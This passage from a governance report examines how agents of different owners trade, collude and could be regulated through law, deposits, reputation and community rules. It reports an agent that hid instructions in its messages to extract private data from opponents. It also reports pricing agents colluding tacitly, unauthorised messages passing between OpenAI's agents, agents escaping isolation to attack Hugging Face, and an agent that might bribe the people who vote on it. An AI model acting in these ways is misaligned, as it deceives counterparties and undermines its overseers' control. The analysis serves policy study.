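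| Community of users | Its members | Quotas, monitoring, contributions to upkeep | Penalties that rise with each offence, up to exclusion | Outsiders, unless someone can lock them out |

Model developers don't fit neatly into this table. They may have no part in a deal between two companies' agents, yet how they train their models shapes how both agents behave. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, citing two anonymous Financial Times sources, reports that Anthropic is preparing negotiation norms for its agents. Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. The norms would cover when an agent must return to its user and how far it should distrust the other agent.

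Some distrust is sensible. In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with more than 180,000 negotiations, one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that made opponents reveal private information. Anthropic could train its own agents not to do this, but it can't retrain a competitor's.

### Law that already applies

Competition law applies to a company that tells its agents to fix prices just as it does to one that tells its employees to. It is less clear how the law applies when agents fix prices without anyone telling them to.

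The most far-reaching law written specifically for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It also covers companies based elsewhere if people use their systems' output in the EU. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act. But most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are regulated products and their safety components, or systems meant for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that researches the battery market is probably not high-risk, and neither is the agent that sells it data. Lawmakers have also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

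The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its safety chapter lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous. This comes close to a rule about interactions between agents, but it is addressed to the developers of the most capable models, not the companies whose agents interact.

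Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents break three of the Act's assumptions: that someone can define a system's limits when it is deployed, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that each duty will belong to a clear role. An orchestrator that adds a searcher and connects it to a stranger's sales agent changes the system after it has been assessed. Responsibility is also spread over the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the company that uses it, each of which depends on information from the others. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. A deal between two agents makes it worse because it involves two such sets of companies, which may have no dealings with each other. The split in enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could also delay a response.

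In the United States, Mayer Brown describes a patchwork of state laws and sector-specific rules. Two proposals would go further, but neither had become law when the accounts cited here were published. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which, according to Dickinson Wright, could expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that Delaware has proposed a new type of corporate entity for AI agents. In December 2026, Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

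### Guidance without legal force

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework that it described as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying AI agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

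The revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals with interactions between different owners' agents more directly than most official documents. IMDA warns of tacit collusion between different organisations' pricing agents, and adds that outcomes are harder to test for when an organisation can't inspect the other side's system.

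Its remedies, though, are steps each organisation takes on its own. Under the framework, a company should give each agent a unique identity tied to an accountable person or department, agree on obligations with outside providers, and restrict an agent's access if its provider offers too little security or information. In one case study, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents bundled with a vendor's software to that vendor's own systems by default. This prevents many bad interactions by keeping those agents away from agents in other systems. Such limits don't protect a customer whose suppliers collude, because the suppliers would have to impose them on themselves.

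Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave stricter advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), released on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They also recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents, refusing access to any agent that isn't on it, and forbidding agents to delegate without approval unless the permission is time-limited and recorded.

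Such a registry can be complete inside one company, but separate companies would have to agree on whose registry to use. If 20 sellers each ran one agent and kept a separate list of the other 19, they would have 380 entries to keep up to date. A shared registry would need only 20, but whoever ran it would decide whom to admit and would hold a good deal of power over the market.

NIST, the US standards institute, has mostly acted as a convener. In February 2026, it promised in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In October, NIST staff and a colleague from the research organisation MITRE published ten principles for agents' identities. Under these principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity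 and authorization*, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, have minimal and temporary access, and leave a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. The identity project also doesn't cover the untrusted outside agents that a company meets on the open web.

Definitions of agent incidents can easily miss problems between owners. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. If the supplier's sales agent sends the searcher a malicious instruction and the searcher obeys, its action counts as instructed,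 so it is probably not a control incident, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident. If two sales agents keep prices high, they may not have broken any policy of the companies that run them. The definition suits its main purpose, training and evaluation inside one organisation, but a regulator who applied it to markets would miss both collusion and the spread of malicious instructions between companies.

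### How large a deposit has to be

Rules for separate owners need penalties that work even when a lawsuit would be too slow or expensive. A marketplace can ask each supplier for a deposit and keep it if the supplier breaks a rule.

Suppose a supplier gains $1,000 by selling "exclusive" data twice, and the marketplace detects one such breach in five. With a deposit of D, the breach stops paying when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

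(1/5) × D ≥ $1,000, so D ≥ $5,000

With a deposit of $3,000, the supplier would lose $600 on average and still come out $400 ahead. Better detection would reduce the deposit needed. If the marketplace caught half of all breaches, $2,000 would be enough. The marketplace could also make the supplier hand back the $1,000 when it is caught. The supplier would then keep its gain only four times in five, worth $800 on average, so a deposit of $4,000 would be enough.

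The calculation assumes that the marketplace can settle one breach before the next begins, but an agent may commit ten before anyone looks. If each has a one-in-five chance of detection, the chance that the marketplace finds at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the supplier has gained $10,000 and can lose its $5,000 deposit only once. The deposit would have to be about $11,200 to deter a run of ten. The marketplace can raise the deposit or limit how many sales a supplier may make before the next check.

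Deposits also cost honest suppliers money. If the marketplace wrongly takes the deposit on 1% of honest sales, a $5,000 deposit costs the supplier an average of $50 per sale. It also ties up more money than the $3,000 price of a dataset. Large firms can afford this more easily, so deposits can push small ones out. An insurer could post the deposit for a small supplier and charge a premium based on its record. The supplier would then have less to lose from a breach, unless the insurer could reclaim the money from the supplier.

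### Why cheap identities defeat reputation

Reputation, which seems to be a free alternative, can fail to deter breaches. Suppose established suppliers earn $200 more per sale than newcomers because buyers trust them, and a newcomer needs 15 sales to catch up. A supplier that loses its reputation and starts again under a new name gives up 15 × $200 = $3,000. If the marketplace detects one breach in five, the expected loss is $600, so a breach that earns the supplier $1,000 is still profitable.

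The lost reputation acts as a deposit, and starting again would have to cost $5,000 to deter the breach. With the same $200 disadvantage on each sale, newcomers would have to prove themselves for 25 sales. Every honest newcomer would lose that $5,000 too, because buyers can't tell a new company from an old cheat with a new name. Friedman and Resnick described this burden in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If buyers treat newcomers better, cheats also benefit. If a new name is free and buyers treat everyone alike, a cheat loses nothing by starting again.

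Agents make the problem worse because an owner can create them in seconds. A supplier can run a second agent that builds up good reviews while the first one cheats, so a replacement is ready before the first loses its good name. On Moltbook, owners had nearly 90 agents each on average. An agent's record may also describe software it no longer runs, since its owner can change the model overnight and keep the name.

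Reputation therefore has to belong to the owner. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted intermediary could issue each participant a single, irreplaceable identifier without revealing who the participant is. A marketplace could do much the same by allowing each company one registration, however many agents it runs, though a cheat could still found another company. Delaware's proposed entity for agents could help if it gave claimants somebody to sue and some money to recover. If the entity cost little to set up and held almost nothing, it would give cheats another identity they could cheaply replace.

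### Promises that enforce themselves

The escrow accounts that Chan and colleagues discussed make a promise binding without a lawsuit. Software can do the same with a deposit. For example, a seller of exclusive data can automatically lose its deposit if the marketplace's records show a second sale. Both sides can see in advance exactly what will trigger the penalty.

This works for facts that a program can check. Deciding whether the data was accurate or a price fair requires judgement. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) divides verification into two parts. One confirms facts that hardware can record, such as which model ran and how much computing power it used. The other decides whether what happened counted as harm, and the parties can challenge that finding. A marketplace could likewise confiscate deposits automatically for double sales but send disputes about quality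 to an arbitrator. Arbitration would take longer, so most agents would make only promises that a program can test, even when these cover only part of what the buyer wants.

### Markets designed for agents

Deposits and reputations can be added to an existing market, but researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed designing the market itself. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a market where agents trade with one another. They ask whether such a market was designed or emerged on its own, and how easily its effects spread to the human economy. They expect a large agent economy to emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a crash could quickly spread from one to the other.

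A designed market could have a barrier, such as a daily limit of $5,000 on the credits each company can buy for its agents to spend on data. A purchasing agent stuck in a loop would then lose its owner at most $5,000 a day. But a complete barrier would make the market useless, because the battery study needs real data that somebody has to pay for. The practical choice is how much may cross the barrier, how fast, and who may close it.

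Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues also propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of credit. If ten agents want the last hour on a shared computer, the hour goes to the agent whose owner will spend the most credit on it, however rich the owners are. They add "mission economies", markets in which agents earn by contributing to a collective goal.

Equal budgets don't make agents equally good at using them. Clubic describes an Anthropic experiment, published in September 2026, in which agents for 201 employees exchanged books. Half the agents had orders to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. But on a score based on Claude's own ranking of the books, ruthlessness gained an agent only 0.02 points, while running on the stronger model gained it 0.12. A market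 designer who wants fair results would therefore have to consider both which models people can afford and how much credit they hold. The designer would also have to give credit to each owner rather than to each agent, since an owner with 90 agents could otherwise collect 90 budgets.

A second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, also from 2025, gives a safety reason for such markets. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single AI system that matches people across most mental work. Tomašev and his co-authors argue that this level of ability might appear first in a group of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. A regulator that tests one model at a time could miss it. They propose keeping such agents in closed or partly closed markets with audits, reputation and oversight. The 2026 cases of agents dividing up difficult work make the idea more plausible but don't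 show that a market barrier would contain such a group, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around the isolation OpenAI had set up.

### Communities that govern a shared resource

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation without selling them off or leaving everything to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily check compliance, and the rule limited how far a rich outsider could exploit the pasture.

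Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share certain features, several of which would suit agents. Suppose ten companies' agents use a small statistics website that can handle 200 requests a minute. The companies register their agents, so everyone knows who belongs. They set a quota to suit the site, 20 requests a minute per company, and lower it to 18 when an eleventh company joins. They choose a monitor that answers to them. A company that exceeds its quota is slowed down for an hour the first time and for a day the second, and loses access only if it continues. The first penalties are mild because an agent may break a rule by accident, and an owner that expected immediate expulsion would have a strong reason to hide the mistake. The companies also agree on a quick, inexpensive way to settle disputes.

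Polycentric governance extends this to many decision-making bodies that act independently but take account of one another. The website's users could set their own quota, and a larger association could recognise their registry and settle disputes between them and the users of other sites. Reid and colleagues expect any governance that exists in open environments to take this form.

The people Ostrom studied often knew one another and expected to share the same water or pasture for years, so they had reason to protect their reputations. Agents can come and go within minutes, so the community's members would have to be the agents' owners, who stay around longer. Villagers could meet before the grazing season, but agents can use up a website's capacity before anyone calls a meeting, so the owners would have to agree on automatic limits in advance. They would also need the website's operator to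 block outsiders, because otherwise any company could ignore the limits by staying out of the community.

### Voting on an agent's computing power

Chandra and colleagues have worked out detailed rules for one kind of community. In their model, the people affected by an agent decide each period whether it may run and how much computing power it gets. The model suits an agent that serves a definable group and does nothing irreversible, such as one that decides when a housing cooperative's shared battery charges.

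Each person can contribute to a fund for the agent or a fund against it, using a currency set aside for governance. The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each, for a score of (5 × 2)² = 100, and one objector contributes 36, for a score of 36. The supporters win even though they contributed only 20 in total, because the formula favors the side with more contributors.

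The agent needs a larger margin to start than to keep running. Suppose the margins are 50 and 20. The lead of 64 is enough to start. If a second objector then contributes 4, opposition rises to (6 + 2)² = 64 and the lead falls to 36, which is enough for the agent to keep running but not to start. If the second objector contributes 9 instead, opposition rises to (6 + 3)² = 81, the lead falls to 19 and the agent has to stop. The gap between the margins prevents the agent from switching on and off with every small change of opinion. Support must also reach a minimum level, so that a handful of people can't authorise the agent while everyone else is asleep.

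A larger lead releases more computing power, but outside safety experts set a ceiling that no amount of support can raise. The decision is issued as a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date, and the chip will not run the agent without one. Researchers have built prototypes of the hardware this requires. The company that runs the agent also posts a deposit, which it can forfeit if the agent does harm. In return, the law would cap the company's liability as long as it stayed within what the community had authorised.

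Chandra and colleagues claim that authorisation tracks the breadth and intensity of support, not wealth. This is slightly too strong, because the single objector could still win by contributing more than 100. The formula can also allow serious harm to one person. If the five supporters each gain a little and the agent ruins the objector's heating, the cooperative might still authorise the agent, so it would need a separate rule to protect the objector.

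Fake identities would break the system. If the objector posed as three people who contributed 12 each, the same 36 would count as (3 × √12)² = 108 and beat the five supporters. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system has already verified that each participant is a distinct human. They regard a different kind of cheating, in which the agent influences the people who vote on it, as the central unsolved problem. An agent that learned which members were wavering could give them cheaper electricity in the week of the vote.

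The model covers a single agent, excludes catastrophic harm and has not yet been put into practice. Chandra and colleagues also accept that a commercial platform may not want to give outsiders a switch that stops its product. They expect adoption only where a regulator requires it, where customers and voters are the same people, or inside a laboratory as an extra checkpoint.

### One authority or many

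One argument for a central authority is that it could require every seller in its territory to register, including those with the most to hide, and could compare the records of two suppliers that have never shared a platform. Another is that it would be clear who had failed if collusion went unnoticed for years. When a marketplace, a standards body and three national agencies share the job, each can blame the others. The EU's AI Act already raises this worry, even though it divides enforcement between only two levels of authority.

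Supporters of distributed governance reply that a central authority will be too slow and know too little about local conditions. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the last duties for high-risk systems will apply more than seven years later. IMDA revised its framework four months after launching it, using comments from more than 60 companies. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because voluntary guidance is much easier to change than a law with penalties. But the users of a website can cut their quota the same day, and if one community chooses a bad rule, others can learn from the mistake without suffering from it.

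Both sides also have to deal with capture, in which companies come to control the rule-maker that is supposed to control them. A central regulator gives them a single target. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and security, argues that the danger arises partly because the companies that build frontier models also hold the expertise and incident data that officials need to judge them. It notes that unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents had been visible inside the company since May 2026, two months before anyone there understood their significance. It acknowledges that OpenAI's voluntary disclosure had value, because the public would otherwise know very little about the incident.

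Distributing authority limits the damage one captured body can do, provided owners and customers can move elsewhere, but it doesn't remove this danger. A marketplace that earns commission has a reason to tolerate high prices. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's large role in writing the AI Act's standards could weaken the limits on agents. A small community of users may depend on its biggest member.

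The two approaches suit different tasks. Setting a request quota for a small website requires knowing how much traffic the site can handle, and a national regulator has no advantage in judging that. But reputation, equal budgets and community voting all fail if owners can create multiple identities, and no marketplace can prevent that beyond its own platform. A state could require large traders to list their agents in a registry under one verified owner, keep records and pay for the harm they cause. Platforms and communities could use the registry while still setting their own prices, quotas and first penalties. The registry would still hold some concentrated power, so applicants it refused would need a right to appeal to someone outside it.

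### Failures that nobody can yet address

Reid and colleagues look for gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but they make no policy recommendations. Some of these gaps would remain even if every rule-maker in the table did its job well.

States lack clear rules against tacit collusion more than they lack the power to enforce them. A state could forbid agents to punish price cuts, but it would first have to distinguish such punishment from ordinary price matching. Until a legislature or court does so, even an investigator with perfect evidence might have no rule to apply.

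Suppose ten battery manufacturers use agents that run on the same model, and the agents all order lithium on the same afternoon. Each order is lawful and sensible on its own. The model's developer may be the only company able to notice the pattern, but it has no authority over what its customers buy and may have promised not to read their data. The manufacturers can't simply agree to share out the lithium, because coordinating their purchases risks breaking competition law. Somebody would need permission to see the combined orders, a duty to keep them confidential, and the power to slow them down.

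When a false report or malicious instruction spreads across several marketplaces, nobody can halt all the marketplaces in time. A court could in principle order every operator in one country to stop, but the order would probably arrive after the agents had finished, and other countries would need their own orders.

The hardest case is an agent whose owner nobody can find. Someone may run an open model on their own computer under a false name, or stop monitoring an agent that still earns enough to pay for its server. There is then nobody to sign a contract, post a deposit or appear in court, and a bad reputation lasts only until the agent changes its name. Payment services, web hosts and marketplaces can refuse to deal with the agent, but each can protect only its own service, so the agent can try another.
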